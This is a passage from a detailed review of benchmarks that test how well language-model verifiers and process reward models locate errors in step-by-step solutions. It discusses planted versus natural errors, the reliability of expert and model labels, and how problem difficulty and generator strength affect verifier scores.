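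One example in *PRMBench* shows how the wording of an altered solution can reveal a planted error. The problem is to compute a product of four factors containing cosines, and the original solution reduces it to a product of squared sines. GPT-4o added an unhelpful detour through the formula for the *sum* of two sines. The altered solution then returns to the correct answer, 1/8, and ends: "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x." A verifier could detect that the solution contained a mistake from this last line alone.

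The same example has questionable labels. Step 9 states that sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2), which is true, but the benchmark marks it as wrong because it belongs to the detour. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking accepted the step and received no credit.

The method also works outside mathematics. A companion set, PRMBench-STEM, has 5,504 altered solutions in physics, chemistry and biology. Needless and circular steps were again the hardest for PRMs to catch.

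### Planting errors in reasoning about software

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. A model can correctly report a use-after-free, a flaw where a program uses memory after releasing it, but give a false explanation of how the flaw arises.

Hu and colleagues had no labelled reasoning errors to test a verifier on, and expert review of every explanation would have been too slow. So they used mutation testing, a software engineering technique in which testers insert bugs into a program to see whether their tests catch them.

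Free text is hard to alter by rule, so the VERA system makes the model fill in a structured record. The record lists the variables and memory operations, the state of the memory after each operation, the flaws the model claims to have found and its verdict. A program can then damage a single entry. Thirteen rules cover eight kinds of error. For example, one rule deletes a step from the record and another flips the verdict.

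VERA has eight checks, one for each kind of error. Six run entirely or mostly on ordinary code, and the other two depend on a language model. Hu and colleagues used 2,768 altered records to compare VERA with language models that did all eight checks themselves. The table gives the catch rates for the six code-based checks, as ranges across five types of security flaw.

| Planted error | VERA | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
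|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of an undeclared execution path | 100% | 68–75% | 42–64% | 99–100% |
| Wrong change in the state of memory | 100% | 0–50% | 62–91% | 100% |
| Verdict that contradicts the reasoning | 100% | 86–100% | 75–94% | 89–100% |
| Missing or invalid step | 59–71% | 10–44% | 63–79% | 94–100% |
| Wrong variable, operation or starting state | 53–68% | 53–75% | 69–79% | 98–100% |
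| Evidence from code that can never run | 44–91% | 20–35% | 22–55% | 100% |

The two checks that rely on a language model were less reliable. With GPT-4.1, VERA caught 20% to 47% of the unsupported assumptions.

Hu and colleagues conclude that VERA matches or beats the language models on the code-based checks, and they attribute Mistral's high catch rates to excessive flagging. Mistral raised false alarms in 9% to 26% of cases on three kinds of error. On the other three, its false-alarm rate was at most 2%, and by the published numbers it did at least as well as VERA. However, the scoring excludes errors that were in a record before it was altered, which could hide the false alarms of a judge that flags nearly every record. In a separate test on ordinary written explanations, Mistral reported missing steps in 97% of them.

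VERA's own false-alarm rate, at most 5% on these checks, is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers preferred to alter records in which VERA had found no errors. A code-based check gives the same result every time it runs on the same text, so these checks were unlikely to raise many false alarms on those records.

They also checked whether natural errors fall into the same eight kinds. Three language models listed every problem they saw in 3,000 unaltered records, and all but 21 of their 41,365 reports fitted one of the eight kinds. This suggests that the categories are realistic, although models rather than people found the errors. It doesn't show that planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones of the same kind. Natural errors also come in a different mix from planted ones, since only about 1% of the reports concerned code that can never run.

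VERA and GPT-4.1 both caught most of the planted contradictions between reasoning and verdict. But when Hu and colleagues applied VERA to unaltered records, it reported contradictions in 65% of them, while language models reading free-text explanations reported them in 0% to 5%. The difference in format may explain part of the gap. Without labels, nobody can tell how much of the rest comes from false alarms by VERA and how much from errors the language models missed. The paper's claim that VERA exposes 87% of the errors missed by free-form judging is also hard to assess, because the paper treats VERA's own findings as correct.

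### Do planted errors stand in for real ones?

The main objection to planted errors is that they may not resemble the mistakes models make naturally. The wording can give them away, as in the cosine example, and the designer chooses which kinds to include. Planted errors are also deliberate, whereas natural ones usually occur when a model is attempting a correct solution. A verifier with similar training may accept the same wrong steps. Lu and colleagues saw signs of this when strong solvers tended to accept wrong solutions from their own model family, a weakness that planted errors would miss.

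Two verifiers ranked differently on planted and natural errors. On the planted errors in *PRMBench*, Skywork-PRM-7B scored 65.1 and QwQ-32B-Preview scored 63.6. On the natural errors in ProcessBench's OlympiadBench tier, QwQ scored well above Skywork, even with a single attempt. This evidence is only suggestive, because the ProcessBench problems are harder and the scores measure different tasks. *PRMBench* also reports a much lower score for Skywork, 36.2, in another comparison.

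*PRMBench* also includes a test on natural solutions, in which thirteen PRMs each chose the best of eight QwQ solutions to each problem in four sets. Their success was only weakly related to their PRMScores, with an average rank correlation of 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. But a PRM can choose a solution with the right answer without finding the faulty step in the others. The PRMs' average results were also within two points of one another, so small random differences could have changed the ranking.

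Planting errors allows comparisons that natural data can't provide. In ProcessBench, harder problems come with different generators, so the effects of difficulty and generator are hard to separate. A researcher who plants errors can put the same mistake into the solutions to an easy problem and a hard one, or at the start and the end of one solution, and see whether the verifier's answer changes. The researcher can also include as many examples of rare errors as of common ones. In PRMBench, for example, each of the eight error categories has at least 750 solutions.

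These comparisons only work if the designer holds everything else constant, and *PRMBench* doesn't fully do so. The PRMs it tested were better at catching errors that came later in a solution, but the kinds of error also differ in where they occur. Overconfident false claims, which PRMs caught best, first appear at step 11.4 on average. Circular reasoning, one of the kinds they caught worst, first appears at step 4.9. The kind of error may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of position. Planting each kind at several fixed positions would separate the two effects.

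## How reliable are the labels that say where the error is?

Benchmarks score a verifier by comparing its verdict with the label, so an incorrect label penalises a verifier that judges the solution correctly. Researchers who plant an error know which step they changed, but someone has to locate natural errors by reading the solution. Experts often disagree about which step is wrong, even when they agree that the solution contains an error.

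### How ProcessBench got its labels

Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics, who had to pass an exam and a tutorial before they started. The annotators didn't have to solve the problems themselves, but when they were unsure how to solve an olympiad problem, they hesitated over their labels and the quality of their work fell. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions and answers, but told them to still check the model's solution step by step.

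Three experts labelled each solution, either naming the step with the error or reporting no error. If they didn't all agree, a fourth expert labelled it, and then a fifth if needed, until three verdicts matched. Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if no three of the five experts agreed. They also discarded the few solutions, under 1%, that had a wrong final answer but in which the experts had found no error. In total they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

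The table shows how quickly the experts agreed on the solutions that remained.

| Tier | Flawed: first three agreed | Flawed: five needed | Sound: first three agreed | Sound: five needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 12.1% | 95.9% | 0.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 16.2% | 91.9% | 3.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 23.1% | 85.0% | 5.9% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 26.6% | 80.1% | 6.2% |

Experts agree less often as the problems get harder, partly because they have more ways to disagree. Even when they all find an error, they can choose different steps, and olympiad solutions have more steps to choose from. This kind of disagreement can't occur when they all find no error.

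The percentages also leave out the discarded solutions. The first three experts agreed on about 2,240 of the 3,400 solutions in the benchmark. If Zheng and colleagues discarded 30% of the solutions the experts labelled, the original set had about 4,860 solutions, and the first three experts agreed on a little under half of them.

More than a quarter of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions needed five experts to settle the label, and two of the five disagreed with the final label each time. About 21% of all expert verdicts on flawed Omni-MATH solutions differ from the final label, compared with 13% for flawed GSM8K solutions. The majority verdict may still be right, but some labels are probably wrong. If one in ten of the flawed solutions had the wrong step marked, a perfect verifier would have a localisation rate of 90% and a balanced F1 of 95%.

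Nobody seems to have published a study in which new experts relabelled ProcessBench or PRM800K, so the true share of wrong labels is unknown.

### What the discards leave out

Discarding disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the benchmark easier. Some of the discarded solutions probably contain errors so subtle that some experts missed them, and a verifier would find those hard to catch too. Experts disagreed more on the harder tiers, so discards were probably more common there, although Zheng and colleagues give only the overall rate. If so, discarding inflates catch rates more on olympiad problems than on grade-school problems.

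Discarding flawed solutions could hide an effect of difficulty on a verifier's catch rate. For example, a verifier might catch 60% of the flawed solutions in the benchmark and 30% of those the researchers discarded, in both an easy and a hard tier. If the researchers discarded 20% of the flawed solutions in the easy tier and 40% in the hard one, the verifier's true catch rates would be 54% and 48%, but the benchmark would show 60% for both.

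This is an inference, and no study appears to have tested it on ProcessBench. Some evidence from physics supports the first half of it. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, labelled 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. They kept the disputed solutions and settled the labels by adjudication. Without access to the reference answer, eight verifiers located an average of 26% of the first errors. They located 38% on the 19 solutions where the physicists' label, a separate label by models and the final label all marked the same step. Keeping only undisputed labels would therefore have raised the score by 12 points, though 19 solutions is a small sample and the comparison doesn't show whether the effect grows with difficulty.

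Experts may all see the same mistake, however obvious, but disagree about which of two neighbouring steps contains it. Discarding solutions with such disputes would raise verifiers' localisation rates but have little effect on their catch rates. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step and 64% of the time to within one step.

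Adjudication keeps the hard cases but makes some labels depend on one person's judgement. In the physics data, the lead author settled 42 of the 237 labels, including 16 of the 24 labels for solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Pandit and colleagues used a third method for Hard2Verify. An annotator labelled each solution, and other people then reviewed the labels in three rounds. The work took more than 500 hours for 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step.

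Reference solutions can introduce labelling errors. Lightman and colleagues gave their labellers the final answers but withheld the reference solutions, because they didn't want to favour one route to the answer. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports an error of this kind, though by a model, Anthropic's Opus, rather than a human labeller. The propositions were only about squares, but Opus compared the new proofs with a human-written proof that also covered cubes, and marked three of the new proofs as incomplete for leaving cubes out. Two mathematically trained reviewers overruled it.

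Reference answers can also be wrong. Yeadon and colleagues closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 of the published answers were incorrect or physically impossible. Even a correct answer may change where a reader looks for the mistake. When the verifiers received the correct answer, they flagged a step after the first error in 35% of flawed solutions, up from 21% without it. No one has tested whether human annotators shift in the same way.

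### Labels after the first error

ProcessBench does not label the steps after the first error, while other datasets do, using various rules. In the invented example below, a solver has to find the total cost of fencing and turfing a lawn that measures 8 by 5 metres. Fencing costs £3 per metre and turf costs £4 per square metre. The solver forgets to double the sum of the sides, so they get a perimeter of 13 metres instead of 26 and a total of £199 instead of £238.

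| Step | Solution | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | Everything after the error is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Perimeter: 8 + 5 = 13 | First error | Wrong | Wrong |
| 1 | Fence: 13 × 3 = 39 | No label | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | Area: 8 × 5 = 40 | No label | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Turf: 40 × 4 = 160 | No label | Right | Wrong |
| 4 | Total: 39 + 160 = 199 | No label | Wrong | Wrong |

The rule in the last column comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early study of training on step labels. Annotators marked the first major mistake, and the researchers labelled that step and all later ones "incorrect". Each label describes whether the solution up to that step is correct, so a sound step after a mistake is still labelled "incorrect".

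One verifier checks only the calculation within each step and flags step 0. Another also flags steps 1 and 4, because they use the wrong perimeter. Both get full credit on ProcessBench for naming step 0. On Hard2Verify's step-by-step task, the first verifier accepts both sound steps but catches only one of the three wrong ones. Its balanced F1 on this solution is

2 × 1 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 50%

while the second verifier scores 100%. A verifier trained on labels like those in the last column might flag all five steps. It would also get full credit on ProcessBench, but its balanced F1 under the Hard2Verify labels would be zero, because it rejects both sound steps.

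These differences affect much of Hard2Verify. Its 200 solutions contain 780 wrong steps. At most 200 of those can be the first error in a solution, so at least 580 come after one. Some of these later steps contain new mistakes, while others are wrong only because they build on an earlier one.

To label the steps after an error, annotators also have to decide which ones depend on it. *AudioProcessBench* has an explicit rule that a later step is wrong if its reasoning relies on the earlier error, and right if it doesn't or if it retracts the error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which covers advanced proofs, mostly avoids this problem by not requiring labels after the first error that invalidates the proof.

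### When a missing justification counts as an error

Datasets differ on whether a true claim stated without proof counts as an error. Suppose a proof needs the maximum of an expression that is symmetric in a, b and c, and one step states without proof that the maximum occurs when a = b = c. The claim is true here, but symmetry alone doesn't guarantee it.

Benchmarks differ on whether a plausible claim with no proof counts as an error. Pandit and colleagues would count it as wrong, because they give no credit for a claim without sufficient justification. Yeadon and colleagues would accept it, since under their rules a plausible claim isn't false just because its proof is missing. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, and let the annotator decide whether it does. In PRM800K, a step is acceptable only if people can easily verify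 its computations, so labellers could reject a correct step for skipping too much.

A verifier that accepts the unproved claim would therefore be scored as correct on one benchmark and incorrect on another. This difference matters most for proofs, where a gap may be the only fault. The ProcessBench experts didn't have to record what kind of error they found, so it isn't clear how many of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions with right answers contain a false statement and how many only leave something unproved.

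Some datasets record how serious an error is. *AdvancedMathBench* distinguishes fatal errors, which break the proof, from recoverable ones, which a small correction or added justification would repair. Its annotators record the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tests automated grading of university-level proofs, and its graders score each proof on a six-point scale from 0 to 1. A proof with an oversight in its presentation gets 0.9, and one with a fundamental logical failure gets 0.25. Two experts grade each proof where possible, and a third settles disagreements. Researchers could use grades like these to check whether a verifier misses broken proofs or only tolerates gaps, but deciding whether a gap is small or fatal still requires judgement.

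### The step that introduces an error and the step that exposes it

A mistake can look harmless when it first appears and only cause a visible contradiction several steps later. A verifier that checks steps in order and stops at the first one it rejects may flag the later step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* proposes a method, PRO, for tracing such errors back to their origin.

One of its examples is a solution about a boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 asserts a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 are medically plausible, but step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a diuretic. GoV, an earlier method that only checks forwards, flagged step 5 as the error. The label places the error at step 2, which PRO identified.

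PRO uses a language model, without further training, to judge whether each step follows from what came before and can support the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks them again. The first remaining failure is where the error becomes visible. The model then lists up to five steps that could be the source, rewrites each one to check whether that removes the problem, and uses the results to choose the most likely source.

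PRO improves only slightly on GoV when the errors are natural. In tests with four language models on ProcessBench's GSM8K tier, its balanced F1 averaged about 0.6 points higher. The published rates imply that, for the four models in turn, PRO located 0, 12, 2 and 4 more first errors than GoV but accepted 1, 13, 0 and 1 fewer sound solutions.

PRO did better than GoV on 450 medical solutions, half of them with planted errors. It located 8 to 15 percentage points more of the errors, though it accepted 2 to 11 points fewer of the sound solutions. On an arithmetic puzzle of adjustable length, the two methods scored about the same on the shortest version, but PRO scored 57% and GoV 47% on the longest. This fits the idea that an error in a long solution can affect more steps before it becomes visible. However, PRO also examines each solution more thoroughly than GoV, which could explain part of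 its lead.

The paper doesn't measure how often errors in natural solutions start in one step and become visible in another, so the size of the problem is uncertain. In the physics data, verifiers without the reference answer flagged a step after the labelled one in 21% of cases and a step before it in 15%. Some of the late flags may point to consequences of the first error, but others may be unrelated objections.

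The label in the diabetes example also depends on how annotators treat missing justification. Step 2 is unsupported, but the physics rules don't count an unsupported claim as an error if it is plausible, so an annotator following them could reasonably mark step 5. Yeadon and colleagues label the first false step, even if a later mistake did more to produce the wrong answer, because they consider judgements about which mistake mattered most less reliable.

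### Labels made by models

Some researchers have replaced the human annotators with models. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can finish a problem it got wrong once someone repairs a single step. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mark 3,197 errors in failed solutions to hard science and general academic questions. A second OpenAI model, gpt-6.1-sol, checked a random sample of 48 errors and confirmed 42 (87.5%).

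The sample has only 48 errors, so the margin of error is wide. If the second model had checked all 3,197 errors, it would probably have confirmed between 75% and 94%. The sample consists of four groups of 12, one for each combination of two solvers and two question sets. In the worst group, the model confirmed nine of the 12, so its confirmation rate for all errors from that solver and question set would probably be between 47% and 91%.

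A larger sample would narrow these ranges, but it would still measure agreement between two models from the same company. If they share blind spots, the second may confirm some of the first one's mistakes. Suppose the second model confirms 95% of the real errors and 70% of the false ones. A confirmation rate of 87.5% would then mean that only 70% of the marked errors are real.

The audit also covers only the passages that GPT-6 Astra marked, so it can't reveal errors that the model missed or show whether the earliest marked error is the first in the solution. GPT-6 Astra was told that every solution was wrong, so the audit provides no evidence about false alarms on sound solutions. These gaps matter less for an experiment on repairing steps than for a benchmark of first errors, whose labels must be right on all three points.

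Human checks have given mixed results. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, two reviewers confirmed 26 of the 29 errors that the model reported. The other three were about cubes. The reviewers read the model's explanation along with each proof, which may have made them more likely to agree. This part of their review covered only errors that the model had flagged.

In a broader comparison by Yeadon and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237 solutions and defended its labels in a debate with GPT-5.5, while physicists independently labelled 174 of them. For 79% of those 174, the models and the physicists agreed on whether the solution contained an error. When both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance. Human annotators in the pilot agreed with each other 43% of the time, though on different solutions, so the low agreement may have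 more to do with the task than with the models.

To find errors that a model missed, an audit has to include solutions the model accepted, and the checkers shouldn't know its verdicts. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna on 600 university-level solutions. Experts rejected 8.7% of the solutions the model had accepted and accepted 18.1% of those it had rejected. These figures may be unreliable, because the caption of the results table still reads like instructions for filling it in.

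The false rejections result partly from the design, because the model reviews each solution eight times and a single objection is enough to reject it. If each review had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging a sound solution, eight reviews would reject about 15% of them. When the reviews name different steps, Fang and colleagues keep the earliest step. A mistaken objection to an earlier step can therefore replace the correct location, even if the other seven reviews all found the real error.

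## Does catching errors get harder as problems get harder?

On ProcessBench, nearly every verifier scores lower on olympiad problems than on grade-school ones. But solutions to the harder problems are also longer, come from stronger generators, and contain more errors that leave the final answer correct, and each of these differences could lower the score. A study that varied difficulty and generator separately found that harder problems mainly made verifiers reject more correct answers and had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they caught. The two results conflict less than they seem to because the studies define a flawed solution differently.

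### Three measures of difficulty

The simplest measure of a problem's difficulty is its source, which Zheng and colleagues used for ProcessBench's four tiers. This needs no calculation, but one source can contain both easy and hard problems. For example, 15 language models solved one problem from MATH, ProcessBench's second-easiest source, in only 7.5% of attempts on average. In that problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, and the bags match only if he picks one of the two that share a colour, so the answer is 1/3.

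That figure comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which measures difficulty by pass rate. Each of 15 models attempts a problem 64 times, and the problem's score is the share of right answers, averaged over the models. A high score means an easy problem. The score depends on the models used. These were mostly open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and a problem that was hard for them may be easy for newer ones.

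Pass rates also require an answer key. As a check, Zhou and colleagues estimated difficulty without one, from how much a small model's answers varied over eight attempts. If pⱼ is the share of attempts that gave answer j, then

Difficulty = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 8

This difficulty estimate is 0 if all eight answers agree, 1 if all eight differ, and 1/3 if they split evenly between two answers. The main trends with difficulty stayed the same. However, a problem looks easy by this estimate if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

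The third measure is solution length. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, argue that a longer solution has more places where an error can go unnoticed and a longer chain of dependent steps to follow. They measured length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The last two columns of the table are calculated from published counts.

| Solutions | Mean tokens | Median tokens | Mean steps | Tokens per step |
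|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 264 | 248 | 5.2 | 51 |
| MATH | 510 | 430 | 6.5 | 79 |
| OlympiadBench | 759 | 700 | 8.8 | 86 |
| Omni-MATH | 755 | 715 | 8.3 | 91 |
| Hard2Verify | 2,008 | 1,383 | 9.3 | 216 |

Counting steps would hide most of the difference in solution length between the olympiad tiers and Hard2Verify, the benchmark of frontier models' solutions. Hard2Verify's solutions have about as many steps as OlympiadBench's, but each step is two and a half times as long. Length also depends on the model, because some models write more than others about the same problem.

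### ProcessBench scores by tier

The table shows balanced F1 for naming the first error, as Zheng and colleagues published it in December 2024.

| Verifier | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
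| Llama-3.3-70B | Critic | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Zheng and colleagues describe a consistent decline for all models as problems get harder, though there are small exceptions. GPT-4o and QwQ, for example, did slightly better on Omni-MATH than on OlympiadBench. The size of the decline varies widely. From the easiest tier to the hardest, o1-mini lost 11 points and Skywork-PRM-7B lost 50.

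Training data seems to explain part of this variation. Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K both build on Qwen2.5-Math and scored about the same on GSM8K. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human step labels, lost only 24 points. It did fairly well on olympiad problems even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems. Skywork's threshold was chosen on grade-school problems, but that isn't the main reason its score fell, since the best possible threshold for Omni-MATH would have raised its score there by only two points.

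Later scores also fall as problems get harder. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports scores of 87.3, 80.6, 74.3 and 71.1 on the four tiers for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a PRM trained on step labels. Nikulkov's own PRM, which has 8 billion parameters and learned only from the correctness of final answers, scored 68.9 on GSM8K and 28.3 on Omni-MATH. The models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. By 2026, Wang and colleagues considered the two easier tiers effectively saturated, meaning that modern models score too well on them to be told apart.

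The two rates behind these scores don't always fall together.

| Verifier | Localisation rate, GSM8K | Localisation rate, Omni-MATH | Acceptance rate, GSM8K | Acceptance rate, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5% | 28.2% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.8% | 36.6% | 96.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% | 45.2% | 91.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6% | 55.7% | 95.3% | 68.0% |
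| o1-mini | 88.9% | 74.8% | 97.9% | 91.7% |

Llama-3.3-70B went on accepting sound solutions but located far fewer errors. GPT-4o and QwQ got much worse at both.

Longer solutions could lower scores by giving a verifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and catches 60% of wrong ones, however hard the problem. It accepts 90% of sound five-step solutions (0.98⁵) and 83% of sound nine-step ones. It locates 58% of first errors that come after two sound steps (0.98² × 60%) and 55% of those that come after four. Accumulating false alarms would therefore lower acceptance more than localisation. Llama-3.3-70B shows the opposite pattern, losing 44 points in localisation and 6 in acceptance, so false alarms can't explain most of its decline. Length may still matter in other ways, for instance if errors are harder to spot in longer steps.

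### Right answers from flawed reasoning

The kind of error also changes between tiers. The share of right answers that rest on flawed reasoning rises from 3.5% for GSM8K to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The mix of generators doesn't explain the rise, because Zheng and colleagues found higher rates on harder problems for every generator. Problem type probably contributes to the Omni-MATH figure, because about a third of that tier is open-ended and a correct conclusion is little evidence that a proof is complete.

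Errors that don't lead to a wrong answer are harder to catch for a verifier that relies on knowing the answer. In GSM8K, 3% of flawed solutions still reach the right answer, compared with 34% in Omni-MATH. If a verifier located 70% of errors that lead to a wrong answer and 30% of those that don't, its overall localisation rate would fall from 69% on GSM8K to 56% on Omni-MATH, even though its rate for each type of error stayed the same.

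The published rates limit how much this can explain. If GPT-4o had missed every error in solutions with right answers, and had otherwise done equally well in both tiers, its localisation rate would have fallen from 70.0% to 47.7%. It fell to 45.2%, so the change in the type of error could account for nearly all of the drop. For Llama-3.3-70B, the same calculation gives 49.4%, far above the actual 28.2%, so something else must have made the Omni-MATH errors harder for it to locate. o1-mini located 74.8% of the errors in Omni-MATH, where only 65.9% of the flawed solutions have a wrong answer, so it must have located at least a quarter of the errors in solutions with right answers.

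### Fifteen models check one another

Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and verifiers. The problems included 2,347 math problems from eight collections, ranging from GSM8K to olympiad and other competition problems, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions, and 901 problems that tested reasoning about short texts or science. Each generator attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers selected eight of its solutions, four with right answers and four with wrong ones where possible. Each verifier explained its reasoning and then accepted or rejected the whole solution, without having to say which step was wrong.

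The study sorted the problems into four equal groups by average pass rate. As the problems got harder, verifiers accepted fewer of the right answers, in all three subject areas and across model families. The share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. Both results held for a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and for two other prompts, one with an instruction to solve the problem first.

The researchers attribute this to verifiers often solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Qwen2.5-3B correctly answered 1/3 to the problem about the coloured balls. As the verifier, GPT-4o correctly counted six balls that Bob could choose from, two of which would work, but then incorrectly required him to return one particular ball. It calculated 1/5 and so rejected the solution.

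To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers from each difficulty group. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution or claims about the answer in 39.1% of the false rejections. This figure depends on GPT-4.1-mini's judgment, but the share rose with difficulty, as expected if the explanation is right.

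A simple model shows why this habit would lower acceptance without much effect on the catch rate. Suppose the verifier accepts a solution only if its answer matches the verifier's own. It solves a share s of the problems, whether or not the generator got them right. When both models are wrong, they give the same answer with probability m. Then

Acceptance rate = s

Catch rate = 1 − (1 − s)m

Suppose a verifier solves each problem itself and rejects any answer that differs from its own. When its own answer is wrong, it matches the wrong answer being checked 10% of the time. If the verifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 30% on harder problems, the share of correct answers it accepts falls by the same 60 points, but the share of wrong answers it rejects falls only from 99% to 93%. Two models rarely make the same mistake when the answer can be any number, so the verifier usually rejects a wrong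 answer even when its own is wrong too.

A verifier that checks answers by matching them against its own can do worse than a coin toss when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It then accepts no right answers. The generator's wrong answers are equally likely to be either of the two wrong options, so the verifier catches half of them, and its balanced accuracy is 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this argument to explain why some verifiers scored below 50% on hard language-reasoning questions.

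### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

To compare generators fairly, Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. For each problem, they drew one wrong solution from each generator, then repeated the draw eight times and averaged the results. Because the problems were the same for each generator, differences in problem difficulty couldn't explain differences in catch rate.

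Verifiers caught a far smaller share of the mistakes made by stronger generators. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The decline appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly all the verifiers. Acceptance rates changed much less and were mostly above 70%.

Weaker models tend to make mistakes that are easy to spot. In one problem, two people each choose one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted this case as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction. When GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing answers, it found fewer of them in solutions from stronger models. Stronger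 models more often miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there.

The drop from 68% to 17% may be partly because the models resemble each other, since Alibaba made both Qwen models. Lu and colleagues measured how similar different models' solutions were by converting them into numerical vectors. The more similar two models were, the more of the generator's wrong answers the verifier accepted, even when the models came from different families. Errors in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong, a strong model is more likely than a weak one to give the correct answer, and a verifier that accepts it is marked as having missed an error.

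ProcessBench's olympiad tiers rely more on large generators than GSM8K does, so verifiers would probably find fewer errors in those tiers even if the problems were equally hard.

### When a better solver is a better verifier

Zhou and colleagues compared verifiers' balanced accuracy on problems that the 15 models solved at different average rates. Across all problems, models that solved more were also better verifiers, but this relationship changed with difficulty.

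On hard mathematics problems, with average pass rates of 10% to 30%, verifiers' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% as their solving ability increased. In part of this range, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70%. On medium problems, with pass rates of 40% to 50%, verifiers improved steadily with solving ability (correlation above 0.9). On easy problems, with pass rates of 80% to 90%, they improved steadily until they could solve about 90% of the problems, after which small gains in solving came with large gains in checking.

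On the easiest problems, solving ability no longer distinguished the verifiers. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, but their balanced accuracy differed by about ten points. A verifier can solve a problem and still accept a well-written wrong solution to it. The matching model above doesn't account for this because it assumes that verifiers only compare answers, so one that solved every problem would catch every wrong answer.

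These patterns also affect when a strong verifier is worth using. On 181 mathematics problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma2-9B's accuracy was 10.3 points below that of the larger Gemma2-27B. When the researchers kept only solutions that GPT-4o accepted, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier on very easy problems, very hard problems and the work of strong generators. But neither verifier helped much in those cases, raising accuracy by at most ten points.

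### Why the two studies show different declines

Zhou and colleagues label solutions by their final answers alone, while ProcessBench uses labels from experts who read the reasoning. A solution that reaches the right answer through a mistake therefore counts as correct in Zhou and colleagues' data, and a verifier that rejects it gets a lower acceptance rate. ProcessBench labels the same solution as flawed, so accepting it lowers the verifier's localisation rate.

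The table shows how much this matters by scoring two hypothetical verifiers on ProcessBench's solutions, each under the labels that penalise it. One finds every error in the reasoning. The other ignores the reasoning and accepts any solution that reaches the right answer.

| Tier | Perfect reasoning checker: acceptance rate under final-answer labels | Perfect answer checker: catch rate under expert labels |
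|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.5% | 96.6% |
| MATH | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 67.8% | 75.6% |
| Omni-MATH | 48.2% | 65.9% |

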